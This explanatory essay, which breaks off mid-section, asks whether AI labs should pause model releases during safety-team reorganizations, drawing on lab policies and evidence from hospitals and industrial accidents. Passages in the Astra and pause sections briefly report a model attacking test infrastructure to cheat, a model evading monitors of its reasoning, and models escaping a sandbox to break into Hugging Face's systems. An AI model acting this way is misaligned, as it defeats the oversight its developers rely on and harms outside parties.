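# Should Frontier AI Releases Pause While a Lab Reorganizes Its Safety Teams?

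## How AI labs decide whether to release a model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable when a lab builds it. Before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new frontier model to the public, the lab's staff test it for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and write up the results. Senior people then decide whether to release it. These tests, reviews and sign-offs make up the release gate. The people who test the model, build the safeguards and advise on release form the lab's safety organization, whatever their teams are called.

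Labs often reorganize their safety teams. A reorganization is a change in who leads, staffs or supervises the safety organization, or in how it divides its work. It can be as small as a new committee chair or as large as the breakup of a department. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this account. A pause would mean that a lab releases no new models until its reorganization is over. Whether a lab should pause depends a good deal on how it makes release decisions and whose work those decisions rely on.

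The labs write most of the rules for releasing a model themselves. Each of the three publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. The current versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026; and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in its present form in July 2026. OpenAI may soon replace its framework. The company was already rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though no successor appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described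 the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. All of them concern what the company calls severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

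Each area has a High and a Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified what those safeguards should be.

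Google DeepMind uses the word "critical" differently. Its Critical Capability Levels are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. For biological and similar weapons, that means a model that could help attackers with low or medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Google DeepMind has added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before a critical level, so that staff have time to prepare.

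Anthropic has loosened its commitment to pause when its safeguards fall short. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI governance research institute, reports that the company first committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next threshold. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others do not. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

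### One model's path through the gate

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a good case to follow because the company published so much about it along the way.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the release decision begins with automated evaluations of every covered model. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order "deep dives," such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

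Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. A perfect score is hard to interpret because a model may have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public (*Path to Astra*, 2026). While working on them, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

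The next step is to compare the results with the thresholds. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence. Test scores inform this finding but do not settle it, and OpenAI calls it a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met that level, the first of its models to do so.

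Safeguards have to protect against both malicious users and models that act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it worked on both problems. In tests where people try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections, including automated filters and account monitoring, have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. To test whether the models would act against its wishes, OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also withheld Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities from most users at launch.

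The company then has to explain why its safeguards are enough in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for further testing or find the safeguards insufficient. The company publishes a shorter account in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

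A lab can approve a model with known weaknesses. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra was less likely to break rules in the first place, and released it. The framework has no formula for this trade-off. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the decision depends heavily on the experience of the people who apply that standard.

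The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision, and the board of directors may reverse it. In its posts of September 1 and September 3, OpenAI mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the person who approved the release. Astra also reached the Critical level sooner than the written rules had allowed for. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It ended up using a blog post, published two days before the release, to set out the safeguards Astra needed.

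### Who tests, who reviews and who decides

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the evidence | Several teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards | Internal subject-matter experts | Internal experts, with outside ones as needed |
| Reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and usually trusted outsiders | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
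| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same unnamed function |
| Oversees | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | No named body for individual releases |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can influence release decisions but cannot veto them. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions. In 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair that committee and that chief executive Sam Altman no longer sat on it.

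Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson in April 2025 as saying that leadership of the advisory group rotated on one-year terms. The framework OpenAI published the same day sets renewable one-year terms for members but no fixed term for the chair, whose role is only "expected to rotate". That wording still stands, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI follows it. Sandhini Agarwal had led the group for about two months when the spokesperson made the statement, so a one-year term would have ended in early 2026. By August 2026, Agarwal and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had both left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI does not name a current chair in the framework or in its main posts on Astra.

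At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the two then rule on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis.

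Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to describe because it does not identify who approves a release. A model that has reached one of the company's levels can go to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For a critical level, that function must also consider a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, welcomes several changes in the latest version but calls its new governance section thin because it leaves open who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

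The effect of a reorganization on release decisions depends on which of these people it involves. If a lab splits up the team that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the advisory group still meets and the chief executive still decides, but they may get weaker reports and have no easy way to notice. If the advisory group loses its chair, the tests can continue as before while the results get less scrutiny. A new chief executive might leave the tests and the review unchanged but accept more risk, or less. A single reorganization can also involve several of these groups. In early 2025, OpenAI's head of Preparedness moved to another job, and the company put all safety governance under the advisory group and spread the preparedness work across several teams.

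### When a post is empty

Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the governance sections of the other two policies include a rule for what happens to a pending release when one of these posts is vacant or a team has been dissolved.

OpenAI's closest provision favors going ahead, because it lets the leadership decide without the advisory group. Anthropic promises to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. If the post were empty, that approval would be missing, but the governance section does not specify whether a release would then wait or whether a stand-in could approve it. Google DeepMind names no post that could fall vacant. It does promise an early review of its framework if it has reason to think that its adherence has been "materially undermined". The loss of a testing team could perhaps count, but the company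 is not obliged to hold a release during the review.

Anthropic also commits to reporting noteworthy departures from the safety practices it has described, generally in a later Risk Report. Outsiders might therefore learn of a disruption months after the affected model went on sale. In the meantime, the executives who approve releases largely decide whether to delay one until a vacancy is filled.

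### Release and internal use

Release means making a model available to users outside the lab. Labs often do this in stages. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment when it shares a model with a few trusted testers and judges the risk low.

A lab can use a model internally well before releasing it, for instance to write code for the lab's own researchers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it internally. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, though it extends other safeguards to internal uses it considers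 high-risk. Anthropic allows itself up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed.

A pause on release does not stop a lab from training a model or using it internally, and models already on the market stay available. Stopping training is a separate decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company also did this in the summer of 2026, when it halted some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, six days before Astra came out. It halted training because, in July, models it was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems belonging to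 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a pause on releases would not have prevented it.

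## The argument for pausing, and which reorganizations it covers

The labs' policies don't specify how to handle a release while the safety teams are being reorganized. Under a stability rule, a lab would release no new model until the reorganization was over. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the safety organization contributes to a release decision and how much of that contribution is lost during a reorganization.

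### Knowledge, authority and capacity

A release gate needs three things from the safety organization. The first is knowledge of which tests people ran, what the tests found and which questions remain open. Some of this is written down. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. But testers also know which results they distrust and why, and they may never write that down. For example, OpenAI's staff knew not to rely on GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a standard hacking test, but a newcomer who saw only the score might have trusted it.

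Authority, meaning the standing to delay a launch, is partly formal and partly personal. Since OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, its influence depends on whether executives take its warnings seriously. A safety lead who has worked with those executives for years might get an extra week just by asking, while a successor with the same title might be refused.

Capacity means having enough qualified people with enough time. It can fall short even when nobody leaves, because the work can grow. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary from July 2026, quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that demands on safety were rising as the company trained models faster and shortened its release cycles.

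Stability is different from all three because it means only that the organization is not changing. A stable team can be excellent, or it can have been understaffed and easy to ignore for years.

### The five premises

The argument for pausing runs as follows:

1. The release gate depends on the safety organization's knowledge, authority and capacity.
2. A reorganization lowers them for a time.
3. The people running the gate cannot reliably tell how much they have lost.
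4. Waiting until the reorganization is over avoids harm instead of postponing it.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the costs of delay and the incentives the rule creates.

Therefore, a lab should pause releases while it reorganizes its safety organization.

Premise 3 is the reason for wanting a fixed rule. If managers could see how much a reorganization had weakened their review, they could hold back the releases it affected and proceed with the others. They would then be following a readiness rule, which lets a lab release a model only if it has shown that the release gate works, whether or not a reorganization is under way. The stability rule is for people who doubt that a lab can show this reliably.

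Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the benefit of waiting depends on it. Let *p* be the chance that the gate lets a dangerous model through during the reorganization, and *q* the chance that it does so afterward. If such a mistake would cause harm *H*, waiting reduces the expected harm by (*p* − *q*) × *H*. Suppose *p* is 2% and *q* is 1%. Waiting then halves the risk. But if the people who understood the tests have left and nobody ever relearns what they knew, *q* is also 2%, and a three-month pause delays the possible mistake without making it less likely, however large *H* is.

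The first four premises establish only that waiting would reduce risk. Someone can accept them and still reject the conclusion, because the reduction may be too small to justify the delay.

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend. OpenAI's rules reflect it by letting leadership reappoint advisory group members to preserve "continuity of knowledge and experience" and by making leadership responsible for resourcing the work. Similarly, companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to making clear who is responsible for managing serious risks at every level. They also commit to giving those people staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge.

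These documents show what their drafters thought a gate needs, which is weaker than evidence that gates fail without it. A better argument comes from considering what happens when one of the three is missing. Without authority, testers can find a danger but can't stop the launch. Without knowledge, they can have the right to object but not know what to object to. Without capacity, they may know which test to run but have no time to run it. A lab can't make up for a complete lack of one by adding more of another.

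One objection is that automated tests give the same scores whoever works at the lab. OpenAI adopted such tests partly to keep up with more frequent releases, and they let fewer people carry out a review. But OpenAI treats the scores as one input to a broader judgment, and someone has to know what the tests miss. The objection is stronger for small updates to models far below any capability threshold, where little depends on judgment. So premise 1 gives a stronger reason to pause the release of a model like Astra than to pause every release.

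### Six hypothetical reorganizations

If a stability rule counted every hire and resignation in the safety organization as a reorganization, a large lab would hardly ever release anything. A workable rule needs a narrower trigger. The table is based on the assumption that the rule applies when a lab changes its safety teams, their reporting lines or the holder of a leading safety post.

| Hypothetical case | Knowledge | Authority | Capacity | Does the rule apply? |
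|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head leaves and a trained deputy takes over | Mostly kept | May dip at first | Slightly lower | Yes |
| Only the reporting line moves, to the research chief | Kept | Probably lower | Kept at first | Yes |
| A team is split by subject and nobody leaves | Details kept, overview at risk | Less clear who can object | Same headcount | Yes |
| Half the evaluators resign but the chart is unchanged | Much lower | Same on paper | Much lower | No |
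| A stronger team replaces a weak one | Open questions may get lost | Same or higher | Higher | Yes |
| The advisory group's chair rotates on schedule | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Yes, unless exempt |

A pause would achieve little when a trained deputy takes over, because the deputy already knows which issues the team hasn't resolved. Executives may listen less readily to a new head for a while, and somebody has to do the deputy's old job, but these are minor problems.

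A scheduled change of chair is similar, and a sensible rule would exempt it, but the exemption would need a limit. If OpenAI's leadership replaced most of the group's members when their terms ended, the group would lose much of its experience even though every change was on schedule.

Changing who the safety teams report to causes a different problem. The teams lose no knowledge or staff, but they now answer to the person whose models they may need to delay. Stan (2026) reported such a change at OpenAI in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that it moved safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. The change could also help, since a research chief who is responsible for safety may act on a warning sooner than one who hears it from another department. The European code allows for both possibilities.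 Its model arrangement makes executives such as the head of research responsible for managing the risks, and has a separate executive, who runs neither research nor products, monitor how they do it.

If the new reporting line weakens the safety teams, a pause will not help, because the loss lasts as long as the reporting line does. After a three-month pause, the same person would still be in charge. Premise 2 is therefore wrong that the loss lasts only "for a time", and premise 4 fails as a result. Critics of such a change should ask the lab to reverse it or add an independent monitor.

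Splitting a team by subject is harder to judge. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes such a split, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks and apparently no job losses, and objects that no single team "now holds the whole picture". This matters because the risks are connected. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a model that can evade its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A biologist judging whether a safeguard is adequate may therefore need information that only the cybersecurity specialists have.

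TNW also gives the case for splitting a central team. Its warnings can end up in a file that nobody acts on, while specialists who work alongside the engineers can influence the system as it is built. A pause during such a split might help if the specialists used it to agree on who combines their findings and who can object to a launch. Otherwise, the overview would still be missing when the pause ended.

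The mass resignation is the most worrying of the six cases, but the rule does not apply to it because the lab keeps the same teams, managers and reporting lines while losing half the people who know how to do the tests. Individual departures can matter too. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. Any knowledge he had not passed on left with him, and the organization chart need not have changed. A lab could add a second trigger, such as the loss of a quarter of its evaluators within three months, but this would measure capacity directly, which is a step toward a readiness rule.

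When a lab replaces a weak safety team with a stronger one, it has better reason to pause releases before the change than during it. Yet the stability rule allows releases while the weak team is in charge and stops them once the lab starts to fix the problem. A short pause during the change could still be useful, because even a weak team knows about unfinished work that its successors don't.

### Stability as a warning sign

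A release gate can work even while the organization around it is changing. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. The appointment changed who supervises the safety organization, but it is hard to see how it made any review worse.

A lab with stable safety teams may also lack a working release gate. Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI's culture rushed the company from one launch to the next and left too little room for care. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, the problem would remain even if OpenAI never reorganized again.

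Supporters of the stability rule can concede all of this. Their best reply is that a reorganization is much easier to observe than a loss of knowledge. Airlines limit pilots' hours on duty, even though hours are an imperfect guide to fatigue, because hours are much easier to measure. A reorganization produces memos, new job titles and announcements, but lost knowledge often leaves no trace, since the people most likely to notice a missing test are the ones who used to run it. A fixed rule also gives an executive who is eager to launch less room to decide that everything is fine.

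This is a good reply, and it holds even if some reorganizations are harmless. But it depends on reorganizations weakening the gate often enough to be a useful warning sign, which is an empirical question. It also depends on people agreeing on when a reorganization is happening, which is harder than it sounds.

### When a reorganization begins and ends

Suppose a lab's executives decide in May to break up a safety team, tell the staff in June and move them in July. If the pause starts on the day of the move, the team may already have been less effective for weeks. Once people know their team is going to disappear, some will look for other jobs, and colleagues may stop taking their objections seriously. Starting the pause in May would cover this period, but it would also let outsiders infer a confidential plan from the sudden lack of releases.

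Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether a reorganization took place. When OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, it told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW pointed out that nobody disputed this division of the work, only whether it meant that the team no longer existed. If a stability rule applied only when a lab "disbands" a team, its application would depend on the answer, and labs would have a reason to avoid that word.

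Reorganizations can also overlap. OpenAI merged safety and research weeks before the reported breakup of the Preparedness team. A rule would have to specify whether changes like these count as one reorganization or two, and whether the second restarts the pause.

The end of a reorganization is harder to date than its beginning. A lab could declare the reorganization over once no posts are vacant, but it can reach that point by abolishing the empty posts instead of filling them. In May 2026, OpenAI listed the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. By August, the people who had held those two jobs had left them, and OpenAI was describing its safety leadership as a set of subject leads under Jain. Checking the new organization chart for vacancies would not have shown whether anyone had taken over all their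 duties.

A fixed waiting period, say 90 days, is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is also arbitrary. It is too long if a trained deputy is taking over, and perhaps far too short if the team has lost half its evaluators.

Testing the new organization would be the most informative approach. The lab could give the new team an older model whose dangers are already known and see whether it finds them, or stage a warning and see whether it reaches someone who can stop a launch. OpenAI once planned safety drills, but in 2025 it gave them lower priority than continuous red-teaming, in which experts attack a model's safeguards. Red-teaming can reveal a weak safeguard, but it is less likely to reveal that nobody knows whom to tell about it.

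But such a test creates a problem for the argument. If premise 3 is right that the people running the gate cannot reliably tell how much they have lost, they also cannot reliably tell when they have got it back. And if a good test does exist, a lab could use it before every release and would not need a special rule for reorganizations. The stability rule makes most sense if a good test exists but is too slow or expensive to run every time, in which case a reorganization would be the signal to run it.

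Someone also has to declare the reorganization over. The chief executive has the most information, but also decides on releases and usually wants them to go ahead. The new head of safety is closest to the work, but would have to tell the people who just appointed them that the team was not ready. OpenAI's advisory group might be the very group the lab is reorganizing.

The board's Safety and Security Committee looks like a better choice. It already oversees release decisions, and its members do not have launches to deliver. They are too far from the daily work to judge it unaided, so they would need evidence from people closer to it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Judging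 whether a new team is ready to review a release would be a different task, but assessors who already work on site would be well placed to do it.

Regulators are unlikely to make the decision under the current rules. Companies that sign the European code must reassess their safety framework if they have reason to believe their adherence to it "has been or will be materially undermined". The code's examples include serious incidents and weaker safeguards but not reorganizations. They are only examples, so losing half the evaluators could well qualify. Even then, the company would do the reassessment itself and could keep releasing models in the meantime as long as it still judged their risks acceptable.

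## Accidents and incidents after mergers and reorganizations

According to Premise 2 of the argument for pausing, a reorganization temporarily reduces a safety organization's knowledge, authority and capacity. If so, mistakes should become more common around a reorganization and rarer again once people have settled into their new jobs. There are too few AI labs to check this statistically. Hospitals are much better suited to such a test because the United States alone has thousands of them, they merge often, and government agencies track their deaths, infections and data breaches.

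A hospital merger is much more disruptive than most changes to a safety team, so any effect should be easier to see. But mergers also bring new owners and often new budgets, which makes it harder to tell how much harm the disruption itself caused.

### Data breaches around hospital mergers

Hospitals are about twice as likely to report a data breach around the time of a merger, according to *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023). Clement matched records of US hospital mergers with the breaches that hospitals reported to the government from 2010 to 2022, and looked at the year before and the year after each deal closed. The comparison group was hospitals whose own mergers would close at least two years later. They are a better comparison than hospitals that never merge, which may differ from merging hospitals in many other ways.

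The chance of a breach was 6.1% at merging hospitals and 3.2% in the comparison group. After adjusting for factors such as the target hospital's size and profits, Clement estimated the increase at 4.2 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points.

Outside hackers account for most of the doubling, so it is weaker support for premise 2 than it first appears. The chance of a hacking breach rose from 0.5% to 2.6%. The chance of a breach caused by staff, for instance by losing records or opening files they had no right to see, rose only from 2.7% to 3.5%, which could easily be random variation. If mergers badly disrupted the hospitals' own routines, staff should have caused many more of these breaches.

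More than half of the increase in hacking also came before the deals closed, when the hospitals had not yet begun to combine their computer systems. Clement's main explanation is that attackers who hear about a merger think the hospitals have money and that a single break-in might get them into both. Clement attributes the rest of the increase, which came in the year after closing, to the difficulty of joining incompatible systems.

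Clement also mentions that a technology chief who expects to lose their job in the merger may stop trying to fix problems, which is closer to premise 2. The safety staff of an AI lab could lose motivation in the same way before a reorganization. But the data cannot separate this effect from the hackers' greater interest, and a change of managers in a safety team is less likely to attract hackers than a hospital merger. The doubling therefore probably overstates the effect that matters for premise 2.

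### Patient care after hospitals change owners

Studies of patient care have found smaller effects. In *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions*, Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues (2020) compared 246 US hospitals that other hospitals or hospital systems acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that kept their owners. Death rates and readmissions changed no more at the acquired hospitals than at other hospitals in the same state over the same years. Patients' ratings of their care did get worse, by about as much as if an average hospital had fallen from the 50th percentile to the 41st.

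The study is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it seems, because Beaulieu and colleagues treated the year of the acquisition as a transition and left it out of their estimates. Their main result was for the third year afterward. That makes sense for judging the lasting effects of a new owner, but they would have missed it if care had become more dangerous for six months and then recovered. Patients' ratings, the one measure that clearly got worse, kept falling over the following years.

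Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not. They too left out the year of the purchase. Private equity firms typically load a hospital with debt and sell it within three to seven years. In the three years after a purchase, harm that patients suffered in the hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25% relative to the other hospitals, or about 5 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted fewer of them. Deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise.

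Kannan and colleagues suggest that staff cuts may explain the increase, since private equity firms have cut staff at other hospitals they bought. They also caution that the purchases may not have caused the harm, because these firms do not choose hospitals at random. If staff cuts are the cause, the extra risk would last until the hospitals hired more nurses, even if everyone adjusted quickly to the new management.

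Other changes of ownership did no visible harm. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 rural hospitals that merged with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths from heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the hospitals that merged. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in how often patients were hospitalized after private equity firms bought primary care practices.

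*Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals* (Wissink, Schinkel and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing for a temporary dip because it includes data from the transition. The two Amsterdam hospitals merged their boards in June 2018. The share of admissions that ended in death or discharge to a hospice was 1.15% in the 27 months before the merger and 1.16% in the 20 months between the merger and Covid-19. After the merger, patients went home slightly sooner.

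The Amsterdam hospitals had prepared well. They had used the same electronic records system since 2016, and they combined their departments in stages over several years. This preparation may be why the merger did no visible harm. But because only some departments were being combined at any one time, the hospital-wide average might not show a problem in one of them. Wissink and colleagues also had no outside comparison group, and their margin of error does not rule out a rise of about 10% in the odds of death.

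### When experienced people leave

Some reorganizations change little except who works where, and for these a study of staff turnover is more relevant than any merger. In *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024) used nine years of monthly records from all 148 general hospital trusts in England's National Health Service to check whether more patients died in the month after an unusually large share of nurses or senior doctors had left.

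Moscelli and colleagues found that higher turnover among nurses and senior doctors was associated with slightly more patient deaths. A rise of one standard deviation in nurse turnover, a fairly ordinary fluctuation, was associated with 3.5 extra deaths per 10,000 admissions. For senior doctors, the figure was 1.4. The increase was concentrated among emergency patients, with no clear link for patients admitted for planned treatment.

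This study is useful because it adjusts for the number of nurses and doctors each trust employed. When a trust loses ten nurses and hires ten others, it has as many nurses as before, but its patients seem to do slightly worse. The nurses who left may have taken knowledge with them, or the new teams may not yet have learned to work together. The result doesn't prove that turnover harms patients, because a crisis at a trust could cause both staff departures and worse patient outcomes. But the researchers compared each trust with itself within the same year, so a long-running problem such as a budget deficit is unlikely to explain the result.

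Audris Mockus, a software researcher, found a similar pattern in a large telephone-switching project at Avaya. According to *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of the study, software quality was lower close to an organizational change, and customers reported more defects after people had left. The arrival of newcomers made no difference, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Mockus also noted that organizational upheaval was not the main cause of defects.

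*Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser and pointed out that Avaya had been laying off staff and experimenting with outsourcing at the time. People who fear for their jobs may write worse code whether or not their company reorganizes.

In five open-source projects, which anyone can contribute to, work by newcomers from outside lowered software quality, according to *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*. If Mockus's better results depended on giving newcomers easy work, a lab should not expect to match them when it replaces its departed evaluators and immediately asks the new ones to judge its most dangerous model.

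### The Texas City refinery

Statistics can show that accidents become more common after a reorganization, but they rarely show how one leads to the other. Accident investigations are better at that. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives years of mergers and reorganizations a large share of the blame.

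The refinery belonged to Amoco until the company merged with BP at the start of 1999. Amoco had a central group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks. BP disbanded the group and left most of its work to individual business units. In the same year, BP called for a 25% budget cut.

One of the savings directly affected the unit that later exploded. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the safety board, told Congress that two operators had watched that unit and a neighboring one from a control room until BP eliminated one of the jobs in 1999 (Merritt, 2007). In 2001 the company gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. It also cut the number of training jobs by nearly 75%.

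Meanwhile, BP kept reorganizing the refinery. In 2001 it combined the refinery with four chemical plants, and the process safety staff no longer reported to the person running the refinery. BP undid this arrangement in 2003 and 2004. The refinery had five managers from 2001 to 2003 alone. BP's own rules required it to assess how such changes would affect safety, but managers generally only discussed the effects informally. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" over so short a time.

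On the day of the accident, workers restarting the unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep while the control room display showed less than 8 feet, and a high-level alarm failed to go off. The tower overflowed into a drum, the liquid shot out of the drum's open stack, and the vapor exploded. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers next to the drum.

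The reorganizations plausibly contributed in several ways. An operator with fewer units to watch might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower. Better training would have helped, since Merritt said operators were especially badly prepared for abnormal situations. The refinery's hazard analysis had also missed that the tower could overflow, so nobody prioritized maintaining its instruments. A strong process safety group might have caught the omission. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of its changes in organization, staff and policy.

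But the refinery had long been dangerous. Accidents there killed 23 people in the 30 years before the explosion, and Amoco had already been cutting costs in the 1990s. BP rejected the criticism of its budget cuts. In EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*, a spokesperson said that BP's own investigation had not found funding decisions to be a root cause.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

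On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) explains that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official review of the accident and devoted a chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, to the reorganization of the Ministry of Defence.

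The reorganization began with a defense review in 1998. The ministry created a new logistics organization and told it to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. It also moved responsibility for each type of aircraft, including the Nimrod, to a project team. The ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the Royal Air Force, cut back its airworthiness audits and removed a layer of senior officers from the chain of people responsible for airworthiness. The leader of the Nimrod team told the Nimrod Review that he felt "abandoned" when that layer disappeared.

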